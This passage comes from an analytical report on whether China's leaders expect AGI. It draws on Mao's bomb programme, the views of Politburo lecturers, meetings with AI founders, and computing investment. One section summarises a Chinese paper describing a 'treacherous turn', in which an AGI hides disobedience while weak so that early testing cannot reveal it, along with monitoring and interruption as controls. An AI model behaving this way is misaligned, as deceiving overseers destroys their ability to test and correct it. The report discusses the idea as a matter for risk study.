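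Mao was more direct with the Politburo in April 1956, saying, "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (*Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*, 1956). Two years later, in *[Mao Zedong's] Directive Regarding the Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs* (1958), he thought it entirely possible to make both weapons within ten years. Outsiders have no comparable internal forecast, with a date, for AGI.

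China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) quotes the government's statement after the test, which again called the atomic bomb a paper tiger and added that "this is still our view at present". Mao's phrase was almost useless as evidence of whether China would build a bomb, since the government used it before the decision, during the programme and after the test. He may have meant it all along, because a leader can think that people exaggerate a weapon's importance and still want one.

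Outsiders learned more from other evidence. In April 1962 American analysts wrote in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) that China's uranium mining and processing strongly indicated that it intended to produce material for a bomb. By July 1963 aerial photographs had persuaded them that the programme was more ambitious than they had thought. *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) noted that Chinese propaganda played down nuclear weapons, but that Soviet propaganda had done the same before Moscow had the bomb.

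The nuclear programme also shows that it is hard to act in complete silence. Zhou wanted to release physicists from administrative jobs, move good students into physics, and teach more than 80,000 people on drilling teams to recognise uranium ore. By 1963 the leadership was no longer hiding its intention. Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Japanese reporters that China would build atomic bombs even "at the risk of losing our pants", according to TIME's *Red China Who Needs Pants*.

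Some of the other signs would have misled an observer. Mao told the Politburo in 1956 that anyone who really wanted the bomb would cut military and administrative spending from 30 per cent of the state budget to about 20 per cent, so that the economy could grow faster. A foreigner waiting for military spending to jump would have misread his intentions, so spending can be a misleading check on leaders' words.

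The comparison with AI has limits. Atomic bombs already existed in 1955, so Mao could decide to build one without making a bold forecast about technology. He was also hiding a state programme, whereas much of China's most advanced AI comes from companies that advertise their work. Finally, historians write about this case because the leaders were hiding something, and they write much less about silences that hid nothing. The case therefore shows that Chinese leaders can conceal a major aim, but not how often they do.

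### Reading too much into ambitious phrases

Someone who knows that leaders conceal things may start to find hidden meanings everywhere. In the published English translation of Zhou's speech, for example, he says that it is "not very hard to master atomic weapons" and that China will be able to do so with Soviet help. In the Chinese text, both statements are about atomic *energy* (原子能). The translator may have known about the bomb programme and read it into Zhou's words.

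Public talk of peaceful atomic energy was poor evidence of a weapons programme. In January 1955, as Shen and Xia recount, the Soviet Union offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to China and several Eastern European countries. China was planning a bomb and the Eastern European countries never built one, so an observer could not have told them apart by the phrase "peaceful use".

Vague official language about AI has the same weakness. The Jamestown Foundation found AGI ambitions in Xi's 2018 calls for frontier research, but he asked for much the same in blockchain. If leaders would be equally likely to use a phrase whether or not they expected AGI or superintelligence, the phrase doesn't change the odds that they do, and neither do fifty such phrases together. Searching the leaders' speeches on other technologies for the same words can help identify such phrases.

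### How each side could be shown wrong

People can hold either view in such a way that no evidence could count against it. One person may think Xi is hiding his plans when he says nothing about superintelligence and revealing them when he mentions loss of control. Another may treat every silence as proof that he doesn't expect superintelligence, and every mention of general AI as a reference to chatbots.

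Probability theory rules out the first of these habits, because if a clear statement would raise the probability of belief, silence must lower it at least a little. In the worked example, a statement would raise it from 20 per cent to 67, and silence lowers it to 14. The average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome was, is the original 20 per cent. The second habit fails because a person who dismisses every possible statement in advance can't learn anything from silence.

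Both sides can avoid this by saying beforehand what would change their minds. People who think the leaders privately expect superintelligence soon should predict some visible preparation before the Five-Year Plan ends in 2030. They should lower their estimate if the mid-term evaluation and the promised plans for particular fields still put nobody in charge of general AI and still assume that people will do most intellectual work. An internal speech in which Xi dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy would be much stronger evidence against their view, because he would have little reason to mislead the officials who carry out his policies.

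Sceptics would be wrong if a similar internal speech showed Xi treating superintelligence as near. They should also become less confident if he said publicly when he expected machines to surpass people, or if the State Council told ministries to plan for that. Another general warning about keeping AI under control should not change their view, because it could apply to existing systems.

The best evidence may take a long time to appear. In 1994, a Party history journal printed excerpts from Zhou's 1955 speech.

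## What do the scientists who brief the leadership believe?

Several of the experts who have briefed China's leaders on AI have published their views, and none treats AGI as a fantasy. Most describe it as distant, and some expect it to come from robots or brain research more than from larger chatbots. Some also fear losing control of it. China's leaders have had the chance to hear these ideas, but this is only weak evidence that they believe them, because Party officials choose the lecturers and help shape the lectures.

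### Who has had access

The experts in this table have had documented contact with the leadership or the legislature.

| Expert | Post at the time | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Professor, Peking University | Lectured to the Politburo on AI, 31 October 2018 |
| Zheng Nanning | Professor, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Lectured to the Politburo on AI, 25 April 2025 |
| Yu Xiaohui | President, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Lectured to the Politburo on future industries, 30 January 2026 |
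| Zhou Bowen | Head, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Briefed Premier Li Qiang's State Council on AI, 11 February 2026 |
| Tan Tieniu | Deputy secretary-general, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Lectured to the legislature's standing committee on AI, 2018 |
| Sun Ninghui | Member, Chinese Academy of Engineering | Lectured to the same committee on AI, 26 April 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Professor, Tsinghua University | Lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019 |
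| Andrew Yao | Professor, Tsinghua University | Received a personal letter from Xi, 2024 |

According to DigiChina, Gao also sat on the committee of experts that the government formed in 2018 to help carry out the 2017 AI plan. Zhou's audience was nearly as senior as the Politburo. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang joined the discussion, so at least two members of the Standing Committee heard Zhou.

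Xi's letter to Yao is weaker evidence of influence. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and is a leading voice on AI safety. ChinaTalk cites the letter as one sign that Xi favours scientists who worry about AI. But the letter congratulated Yao on twenty years of teaching and research in China, where he is famous for training computer scientists. Xi could have written it without knowing what Yao thinks about AGI.

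Three other scientists have official standing, but there is no documented case of them briefing the leadership. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Microsoft executive who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), has received the government's highest award for foreign experts, according to Tsinghua AIR. Zeng Yi heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, and the *People's Daily* published a long dialogue with him about superintelligence.

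### How the Party commissions a lecture

Politburo study sessions can serve political purposes without teaching the leaders anything new. Hu Jintao introduced the sessions after he became the Party's general secretary in 2002, and ChinaTalk writes that he used them to consolidate his power and promote his priorities. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina, wrote in 2007 that the sessions send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders, help carry out policy and improve the leaders' image.

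Party officials tailor the lecture to the leader's priorities, so a lecturer who privately expected superintelligence might leave it out, or the officials might cut it. If the lecture did discuss superintelligence, somebody close to Xi probably wanted the Politburo to hear about it. The unpublished lecture would therefore be much better evidence than the lecturer's other writings.

A session's subject and timing are better guides to what interests the leaders. In 2018 the subject was the current state and trends of AI. By 2025 it included regulation. That session was on "strengthening AI development and regulation" (加强人工智能发展和监管), according to the Xinhua text in China Youth Daily (2025).

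Both AI sessions came about two and a half years after a famous breakthrough. The first followed the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the second followed the release of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk suggests that DeepSeek's rise to fame in January 2025 was a more immediate cause of the second session, since officials may have begun organising it that month.

The choice of Zheng suggests an interest in industry. He works on computer vision and robots, and in 2016 he was already calling for China to pursue basic research and applications together, "grabbing with both hands". He was well suited to brief the Politburo on AI in factories. Zhu would have been a more obvious choice for a lecture on AGI.

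However, officials also look for seniority and political reliability. Zheng had been president of his university and a chief scientist in a major state research programme. ChinaTalk also notes that more lecturers have come from within the party-state under Xi. CSIS's translation of the January 2026 readout names Yu Xiaohui as the only lecturer. He fits this pattern, since his academy works under the industry ministry.

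### Gao Wen and the intelligence explosion

The most explicit discussion of AGI by a Politburo lecturer is in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), which Gao wrote with six colleagues. They define AGI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour. They think that better algorithms for narrow AI will not be enough to produce it.

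They favour studying the brain as the route to AGI. They expect that within about 20 years scientists may be able to analyse animal and human brains in much finer detail, and could then use the results to design new neural networks and "brain-like machines" (类脑机). The 20-year estimate applies to the brain research, so AGI itself could take longer.

The paper's argument about loss of control begins with self-improvement. People would design the first version of an AGI, but the system could then write the rules for its own development far more efficiently than people could. Each improvement would speed up the next until the system was beyond human understanding.

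The next step is what Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn" (背叛转折). People can control AI while it is weak, but once it is more capable than they are in every way and has its own consciousness, they can no longer be sure that it will obey. Testing the system early would not show whether it will obey later, because an AGI could work out its own strategy and change its behavior.

Gao and his colleagues consider several remedies and find problems with each. A machine given the goal of keeping people smiling might do it by stimulating their facial muscles, and no list of rules could cover every situation. They also suggest monitoring an AGI from outside and interrupting it when it acts against human values.

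They conclude that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, disaster is guaranteed by default. They want people to design a controlled explosion instead, with starting conditions that keep the outcome acceptable.

Their term for an intelligence explosion is 智能爆发, the same phrase that Qing Yuan used in *Qiushi* in November 2026. Some readers think Qing Yuan meant only a burst of progress. In the 2021 paper the phrase clearly means more than that, because it follows a description of machines that redesign themselves, and the paper relies heavily on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chinese specialists were therefore using 智能爆发 for an intelligence explosion by 2021, which makes the stronger reading of Qing Yuan's article somewhat more likely.

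ChinaTalk cites the paper as a sign that Xi's chosen experts take AI's dangers seriously. But Gao lectured in 2018, three years before the paper appeared, so officials cannot have chosen him because of it. He is also the last of seven authors, and it is hard to tell how much of the argument is his. Another author, Huang Tiejun, had been promoting brain-like machines as a route to AGI since at least 2017.

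The paper also shows one way such ideas can reach the government. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded the work as part of a consulting project on AI strategy. The paper calls for more timely discussion of what a Chinese AGI policy should contain, and criticises Chinese researchers and companies for paying little attention to AGI safety. If China's leaders don't mention an intelligence explosion, the reason is probably not that Chinese advisers have never written about one.

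Ideas also pass from the leaders to the scientists who brief them. In May 2025 Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) gave its Party branches a reading list that made Xi's remarks at the April study session compulsory. The first optional reading was an article by Gao on seizing the "historic opportunity" (历史性机遇) of AI, with a subtitle about deeply understanding Xi's statements. When Gao explains Xi's views to the public, his agreement with Xi is not independent evidence of what either man believes.

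### Zheng Nanning's three challenges

Zheng has written less about AGI than Gao has, but he also has ambitious goals for AI. According to ChinaTalk, from at least 2016 until 2021 he described three great challenges for the field: making machines that learn without teachers, that perceive and understand the world as people do, and that have "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect". The third goes beyond AGI, since a machine could do most intellectual work without having emotions. ChinaTalk does not report that Zheng set a date for any of them.

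Zheng's warnings are more general than those in Gao's paper. He calls AI a double-edged sword, observes that people have used technology to cause disasters, and wants philosophers and lawyers to help manage the risks. He also asks scientists not to exaggerate or belittle AI's progress. ChinaTalk compares Xi's experts to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who warn that it could threaten humanity, but that comparison fits Gao's paper better than it fits Zheng.

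Both lecturers had combined long-range science with practical uses before either addressed the Politburo. Both co-wrote a sixteen-author 2018 review by Wu, Yang and colleagues, *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: looking back and ahead"), which covered brain-inspired computing, the foundations of AI, and smarter process manufacturing.

### A lecture that the public can read

The legislature's standing committee has less power than the Politburo, but the text of one of its lectures on AI is public. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) told the committee that general AI was an "inevitable trend" and that all-round human-level intelligence was the field's "grand ultimate goal". He also called general AI "strong AI", so he meant more than a versatile product.

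He also told them it was far away. AI could already beat the best Go players and recognise speech about as accurately as a professional stenographer, but it was very weak at abstraction and reasoning, and research on general systems was "still in its starting phase". He called several beliefs misconceptions, including that AI was about to surpass people completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years.

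Tan worried about hype. He blamed several of AI's past slumps on unrealistic goals, and complained that local governments and investors had rushed into AI after AlphaGo's victory. He asked officials to set goals that suited the current stage of the technology.

The economic forecasts he passed on were also modest by the standards of AGI. He quoted an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI would raise China's labour productivity by 27 per cent by 2035. That would be a large effect for a single technology, but a small one if machines could do most intellectual work. He also said an "intelligence dividend" should help to make up for the shrinking advantage of a large working-age population.

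In his lecture, Tan told officials that AGI is coming but also gave them reasons not to plan for it yet. Officials who accepted both points might well write a Five-Year Plan like the current one, which calls for research into paths to general AI and expands universities as usual. But Tan spoke four years before ChatGPT, and he may have changed his mind since.

The same committee still heard a largely practical lecture after ChatGPT's release. Sun Ninghui, a computer systems specialist, spoke about AI and computing in April 2024. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership’s In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China’s AI Strategy* (2024) describes his strategy as a way to develop the real economy and overcome American restrictions on technology.

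The State Council's choice of Zhou Bowen to brief it in February 2026 may suggest a greater interest in frontier AI, because his laboratory develops large models. Zhou has also proposed that safety should advance in step with capability on the way to AGI. According to Xinhua, Li Qiang asked at the session for forward-looking strategies on new technologies and "pathways", large-scale commercial use, and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity. An official would want all of these things whether he expected AGI or just wanted better software for factories.

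### Robots, brains and large models

Zhu has made the most direct appeal for a national AGI effort. In March 2023 he proposed to the consultative conference that China treat AGI as a modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

He had already received a good deal of state support. According to his official biography, he returned from the United States in 2020 as a "strategic scientist" (战略科学家) to found his institute. In 2023 he became director of a new state key laboratory for general AI and started a training programme with the education ministry's backing. The next year, Beijing's city government mentioned Tong Tong, his simulated child, in its annual work report.

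The leadership has not publicly adopted his larger proposal. The Five-Year Plan three years later contains only a short clause on general AI. This counts slightly against the idea that the leaders think AGI will decide the balance of power, since one of their advisers had offered them a plan for AGI. But members of the conference submit thousands of proposals, and Xi may never have seen this one. Or he may have taken AGI seriously but doubted Zhu's method.

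Zhu thinks an AGI should grow up as a child does, by acting in a world and taking on harder tasks. This method has little in common with building ever larger chatbots. In the interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, he calls Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent". One of the agent's tasks in the virtual town is to find out who is responsible for a stray cat. If this counts as AGI, AGI already exists and is much less powerful than what Washington fears. Zhu has also been impatient with talk of doom, complaining in 2017 that a black-hole physicist who had never studied AI was always being brought out to predict the end of humanity.

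Tan and Zhang Ya-Qin also favour embodied AI. CSET names both among the scientists who consider it the approach most likely to produce an early form of AGI. They argue that the physical world keeps a machine's knowledge tied to reality and supplies unlimited data, and that robots can learn on their own and share what they learn.

Zhang is more optimistic about large models than Zhu is. In a talk on large models that Zhang's institute published, the speaker said that ChatGPT had shown the way to AGI, which might be ten or even twenty years away. The speaker expected models to become agents that plan tasks, write code and help produce their own next version. But the speaker also thought they needed new algorithms, because today's models are far less efficient than the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

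This disagreement affects how to interpret government policy. A leader who listened to Zhu or Tan could expect AGI and still see no need to concentrate the country's chips in one laboratory. He might see factory robots as a step toward AGI. CSET argues that China is pursuing practical AI and AGI together in this way. But a leader who had never thought about AGI would also want robots, because China's workforce is shrinking, so the policy does not show whose advice he took.

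### The scientists who sign warnings

In October 2023 Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is a series of meetings where scientists from China and the West issue joint warnings. Yao and Zhang both attended the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) includes the full joint statement.

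Most of the London statement is about people misusing AI. The signatories predicted that within a year, terrorists or lone criminals with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They expected similar dangers from engineered diseases to follow more slowly. Near the end, they mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI as one of the risks still ahead. An official could accept nearly all of this without expecting AGI.

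Zeng Yi was blunter at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he said the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had "always existed" (一直存在). He argued that nobody could build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let AI make their decisions for them. He thought people could begin to lose control with AI agents if they chose to give up their own responsibility. Xi also warned about loss of control in Shanghai thirteen days later. Zeng's speech probably came too late to affect Xi's text, but it shows that a scientist could discuss extinction openly at a major forum in Beijing that month.

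If such scientists have influenced the top of the Party, as ChinaTalk believes, it was most likely through Xue Lan, because he has lectured at three study sessions and signed the Venice statement on catastrophic AI risks. But he is an expert on public policy, and his last lecture was about emergency management. Xi's 2025 request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response used terms that would be familiar in that field, which deals with floods and epidemics. So Xue could have influenced Xi's wording without persuading anyone that AGI was near.

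How the leaders treat open models is a better test of whether they follow these scientists. In London, the signatories wanted governments and developers to test the strongest models before release and to delay some of them. They thought this especially important for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. Three months later, in Shanghai, Xi encouraged countries to keep sharing AI openly.

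## What did leaders want from AI founders after DeepSeek-R1?

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Xi Jinping and Li Qiang met with founders who say they are trying to build AGI. According to the official readouts, the leaders asked for innovation, safe products and help with the economy, but not for AGI. Three of the four readouts do not mention AI. The meetings show that the leaders value these companies, but are weak evidence that the leaders share the founders' expectations.

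| Meeting | AI founders and researchers | Their part | What the leader asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang's symposium, 20 January 2025 | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek | One of nine named speakers | Policy suggestions, and innovation that creates new sources of growth |
| Xi's symposium, 17 February 2025 | Liang, among dozens of entrepreneurs | In the front row, but not a named speaker | Confidence, independent innovation and lawful business |
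| Xi's visit to a Shanghai incubator, 29 April 2025 | More than 30 young founders and researchers | Talked with Xi at a discussion about AI agents | A lead in developing and governing AI, and safe, reliable products |
| Li Qiang's symposium, 19 January 2026 | Yan Junjie of MiniMax | One of nine named speakers | Growth driven by innovation, and stronger demand at home |

### Liang Wenfeng and the premier

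According to Geopolitechs, DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025, and Liang then left for Li's symposium in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing. Officials must have invited him before R1 was public, so the invitation was not a response to the fame that R1 brought later that month. DeepSeek was already known in the industry for cheap, efficient models.

The symposium was a consultation on the government's annual work report. The other speakers were two bankers, two robotics experts, a university's Party secretary, a hospital's deputy director, a deputy director of the National Library and a world champion gymnast. Each represented a field, and Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models. Li asked the guests to report on public opinion and suggest more policies, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt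 work report* (2025).

The readout does not record what Liang said. The finished work report mentioned only applying AI, so the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate concluded that if Liang had lobbied for AGI, he had failed. But Liang may have asked for something else, such as processors, which DeepSeek was short of. The readout may also omit AI only because of the meeting's subject. When Li visited China's main mobile operators around that time, he said that AI was "bringing profound changes to the world".

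Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, spoke at a similar symposium in 2024, the year before Liang, according to a profile of Liang in Business Recorder. Robin Li had said in 2023 that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and that Chinese firms should concentrate on commercial uses of existing models. Liang believed nearly the opposite. He avoided building apps and complained that China's technology industry had spent thirty years making money and ignoring innovation. The premier's office invited both men despite their opposing views, which suggests that it wanted to hear from a prominent AI company and did not much mind what its founder thought about AGI.

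### Xi's symposium with private entrepreneurs

Xi's meeting in February was much grander, with four of the seven members of the Standing Committee attending, including Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang. Six entrepreneurs spoke, and Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) lists their companies: Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang did not speak. The official readout does not name him, but CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, reported from video footage that he attended.

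Chinese commentators studied the seating because it shows which companies are in favour. The founders of Huawei and BYD sat directly opposite Xi, according to Taipei Times (2025). Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* places Liang elsewhere in the front row, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and the chairman of a dairy company. ChinaTalk's Believer saw Huawei's prime position as evidence of an interest in AGI, because the company designs China's AI chips. But Huawei also makes phones and telecoms equipment, and American sanctions have made it the best-known symbol of China's effort to do without foreign technology.

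Xi spoke mostly about the problems of private business. In the Chinese readout, he calls on officials to settle unpaid bills to private firms, make finance cheaper and stop arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures. He wants entrepreneurs to stick to their main business, innovate independently, obey the law, train successors and give to charity. He does not mention AI. In August, *Qiushi* published an article by Xi on the same subject, and the summary in China Information News (2025) repeats much of the February wording about the Party's support for private companies.

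Most analysts at the time saw the symposium as a message to business. In 2020 the authorities had halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and begun a crackdown on technology companies. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba’s Jack Ma*, reported that analysts called the symposium a "symbolic" end to the crackdown. China Policy, in *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*, thought Xi hoped to use DeepSeek and other recent successes to restore confidence. The legislature was about to consider a law to protect private firms, and American tariffs were threatening China's exports.

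Reassurance only partly explains the guest list. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told Taipei Times that it showed Xi wanted private firms to support technological self-reliance and secure supply chains. In 2025 the front row was full of representatives of companies that had succeeded despite American pressure. At Xi's previous such symposium, in 2018, it had included few famous names and a wider range of industries. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, thought the 2025 meeting was meant to encourage investment and display private companies' progress in chips, AI, new energy and robotics.

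Sinocism noted that the heads of Baidu and the online retailer JD.com were not invited. The guest list is weak evidence that the leaders have taken up the founders' goal. Baidu's Robin Li, who doubted AGI, lost his place while Liang gained one, but JD.com's absence had nothing to do with AGI, and neither did the presence of companies that sell milk and animal feed.

### A discussion of self-evolving agents

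Xi visited Shanghai on 29 April, four days after the Politburo's study session on AI. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai, stresses building globally influential sci-tech innovation hub* (2025) describes his tour of an incubator for more than 100 AI companies. There he joined a discussion of "the autonomous evolution of next-generation intelligent agents" (下一代智能体的自主进化).

This meeting brought Xi closer than any of the others to the idea of AI that improves itself. State media reported the theme openly, including in photo captions. But the title does not necessarily refer to an intelligence explosion, because an agent that learns from its mistakes could be said to evolve autonomously without taking over AI research. The incubator holds a discussion on some AI theme every week, but officials prepare carefully for a visit by Xi and could have changed the subject, so they evidently did not think it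 unsuitable for him.

The local Xinmin Evening News (2025) reported that the first speaker was a doctoral student who works on models that handle both text and images and became interested in AI because of AlphaGo. Xi also talked to a French founder. He recalled visiting a technology park in Nice in 1985, when he was an official in Xiamen, and noticing how far behind his city was. He then asked whether China or France now had the better AI industry. The founder found this hard to answer, but praised Shanghai's. In this exchange, at least, Xi was interested in how China compared with other countries, which had also been his theme at the study session.

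He told the group that AI was a young field and belonged to young people, and encouraged them to serve the country. Downstairs he tried on smart glasses in a shop that also sold a stringless guitar and a robotic cat. He asked for more "high-quality, safe and reliable products". He also urged Shanghai to lead in developing and governing AI, and cited China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and huge market as reasons for confidence. These advantages help spread AI through an economy, though data would also help with building AGI.

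Xi's most striking remark was that AI was "entering a phase of explosive growth" (爆发式发展), as translated in Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025). *Qiushi* used the same word, 爆发, in November 2026 in its phrase 智能爆发, an intelligence explosion or burst. Xi was talking about the fast growth of a technology and an industry, and he did not describe machines improving themselves. This slightly supports the milder reading of *Qiushi*'s phrase, since Party writers had an example from Xi of 爆发 meaning ordinary fast growth.

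### MiniMax and the Five-Year Plan

Yan Junjie's company, MiniMax, was one of the Shanghai incubator's flagship firms. It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and ten days later Yan spoke at Li Qiang's symposium. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* counts Yan as the second guest from a company that builds foundation models, after Liang, but this leaves out Baidu, which also builds them. If Baidu's Robin Li is included, the premier had invited the head of an AI company three years running, and Yan's invitation looks more routine.

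This time Li was collecting comments on drafts of the work report and the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan. The other speakers included the chairman of the state electricity grid, a choreographer, a badminton player and Yu Xiaohui, who lectured to the Politburo on future industries eleven days later. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) records Li's requests for innovation, reform and more spending at home, but nothing about AI.

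Two months later the legislature approved the plan, with its new clause on exploring paths to general AI. The clause was not in the Party's recommendations the previous October, and its origin is unclear. Yan could have suggested it, since he has described his own company's route to AGI, but Yu, whose academy advises the industry ministry, could have done so just as easily. The government had also sent the draft to every region and department for comment, and the clause may already have been in it when Yan discussed it.

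### What the founders say they are building

Liang had made his aim public before he met any of the leaders. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves, "Our goal is still to go for AGI," and he expects it within our lifetime. Other founders have been equally open. Zhang Peng of Zhipu says his company was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of the 1930s.

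Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, made the most far-reaching claims about AI. At Alibaba's cloud computing conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, he spoke in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". He said that AGI was only a beginning, and that AI would move on to superintelligence that surpasses people and keeps improving itself. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that he expected it to help cure diseases, find cleaner energy and make interstellar travel possible.

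Wu also had a commercial reason to promote superintelligence. He predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems and run on cloud networks such as Alibaba's. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk told NBC News that this vision of superintelligence was based directly on Alibaba's business model, and Sheehan said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Alibaba's shares soared after the speech. Wu may still believe what he said, but the speech would have been good for Alibaba's business even if he didn't.

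Helen Toner told NBC News that it was wrong to think China cared only about applications, because some researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence. She did not say this of the top leaders. Wu was not named as a guest at any of the four meetings, and Alibaba's best-known attendee at Xi's symposium, seven months before Wu's speech, was Jack Ma.

Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds it puzzling that Chinese founders often talk about AGI while policymakers seldom do. He suggests that part of the reason is that Chinese founders do not usually give the very short timelines that American founders do. A senior DeepSeek researcher's warning that AI might take over human work in 10 to 20 years was unusual. Even a leader who believed the founders might therefore conclude that AGI was possible but not urgent. Chan also found the fast-follower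 outlook at an AGI conference in Beijing in early 2026, where Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams could quickly copy a technical approach once someone had shown that it worked.

### Companies as strategic assets

Press reports have described limits on foreign travel by staff at some Chinese AI companies. Such limits would show that officials consider these people valuable, but a government might restrict engineers' travel because they know trade secrets, foreign rivals might recruit them, or another country might arrest them. These reasons apply to chip designers too. A government that expected AGI soon would have a stronger motive to keep its researchers at home, and a strong motive to keep their models there too. Chan points out that leading Chinese laboratories were still publishing open versions of their most powerful models in early 2026. Li Qiang had just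 consulted the founder of MiniMax, a company that had sold shares to the public and earned over 70 per cent of its revenue abroad.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi gave the keynote. DigiChina calls the release "seemingly coordinated". Samm Sacks visited the company's plain stand, where visitors could win free use of its models if they followed it on social media. A worker there told her that K3 was "the next DeepSeek moment".

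Moonshot had an obvious reason to choose that week without instruction, since much of the world's technology press was watching Shanghai. If officials helped choose the date, they probably wanted a Chinese success to accompany Xi's speech. The launch drew a strong reaction from American policymakers, so it would have served that purpose well. But a government could time the launch of a new aircraft or phone in the same way, so the timing would not by itself show that leaders expect AGI.

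### Shared goal, national champions or reassurance?

The best explanation of the February symposium is that leaders wanted to reassure private business. This accounts for Jack Ma's return, the promises about unpaid bills and the dairy chairman's seat in the front row. It explains the other three meetings less well, because the premier's symposiums were consultations with many kinds of guests, and leaders could have calmed investors without touring a laboratory.

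The leaders' wish for national champions and self-reliance explains more. It fits the prominent seats for Huawei and BYD, Xi's question about France, and the choice of DeepSeek and MiniMax, which had become known in a field led by Americans. It also fits Liang's argument that the real gap between China and the United States is between imitation and originality, and that China cannot follow forever. Xi could have admired this argument without caring whether it led to AGI.

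If the leaders had adopted the founders' goal, at least some of these meetings would probably have gone differently. Liang might have spoken at the February meeting, or Li Qiang might have publicly called for research on general AI, a term the Politburo had already used. The discussion of self-evolving agents is the main evidence that the leaders did adopt the goal, but it is less persuasive because no account describes Xi responding to the theme.

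The leaders have at least had the chance to learn what these founders are aiming for. Liang's interviews were public before the premier invited him, and officials who checked his background would have found them. They evidently did not consider an ambition to build AGI embarrassing or absurd enough to exclude him. But Premier Li Qiang also consulted a gymnast in 2025 and a badminton player in 2026, and consulting someone does not imply that he shares their beliefs or ambitions.

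Access does not guarantee lasting influence either. ChinaTalk's Skeptic recalls that in 2013 Li Keqiang, then premier, invited Jack Ma to exclusive symposiums and praised Alibaba for creating jobs. In 2020 the authorities stopped Ant Group's listing, and Ma largely withdrew from public life.

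## Does state spending on computing look like a bet on AGI?

Chinese spending on computing grew very quickly in 2026, but companies provide most of the money, and the government is spreading its own efforts across many regions, industries and types of user. This looks more like a programme to build infrastructure than a race to build AGI. It is weaker evidence of what China's leaders expect, because a government short of advanced chips might spend similarly even if it thought AGI was near.

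### What a state in a hurry would do

A state that expected AGI within a few years, and wanted to build it first, would probably concentrate its best chips in a few places. Training a large model uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they work best close together. Running a finished model is easier to split between sites, because each request needs only a few chips. Scattered data centres can therefore support widespread use of AI, but they are poorly suited to training the most capable models.

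In a crash programme to build AGI, the state would give frontier laboratories priority over robots and electric cars for chips, electricity and money. It would also build data centres before it had customers for them, because leaving them half-empty would be better than losing a race that might settle the balance of power. It would probably tighten secrecy too, for instance by ending sales of computing power to foreigners. Each of these signs can have another cause, so the case for a crash programme would be much stronger if several appeared together.

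### What the state is paying for

The largest sums are for the national computing network. It builds on "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a 2022 programme to put data centres in western regions, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve customers in the crowded east. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones where planners match computing with electricity supply. In Inner Mongolia, for example, green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the climate cools the machines for nearly ten months a year. Xiao Hongwei, a government researcher, told Xinhua that the network could serve model training, film rendering, autonomous driving and finance.

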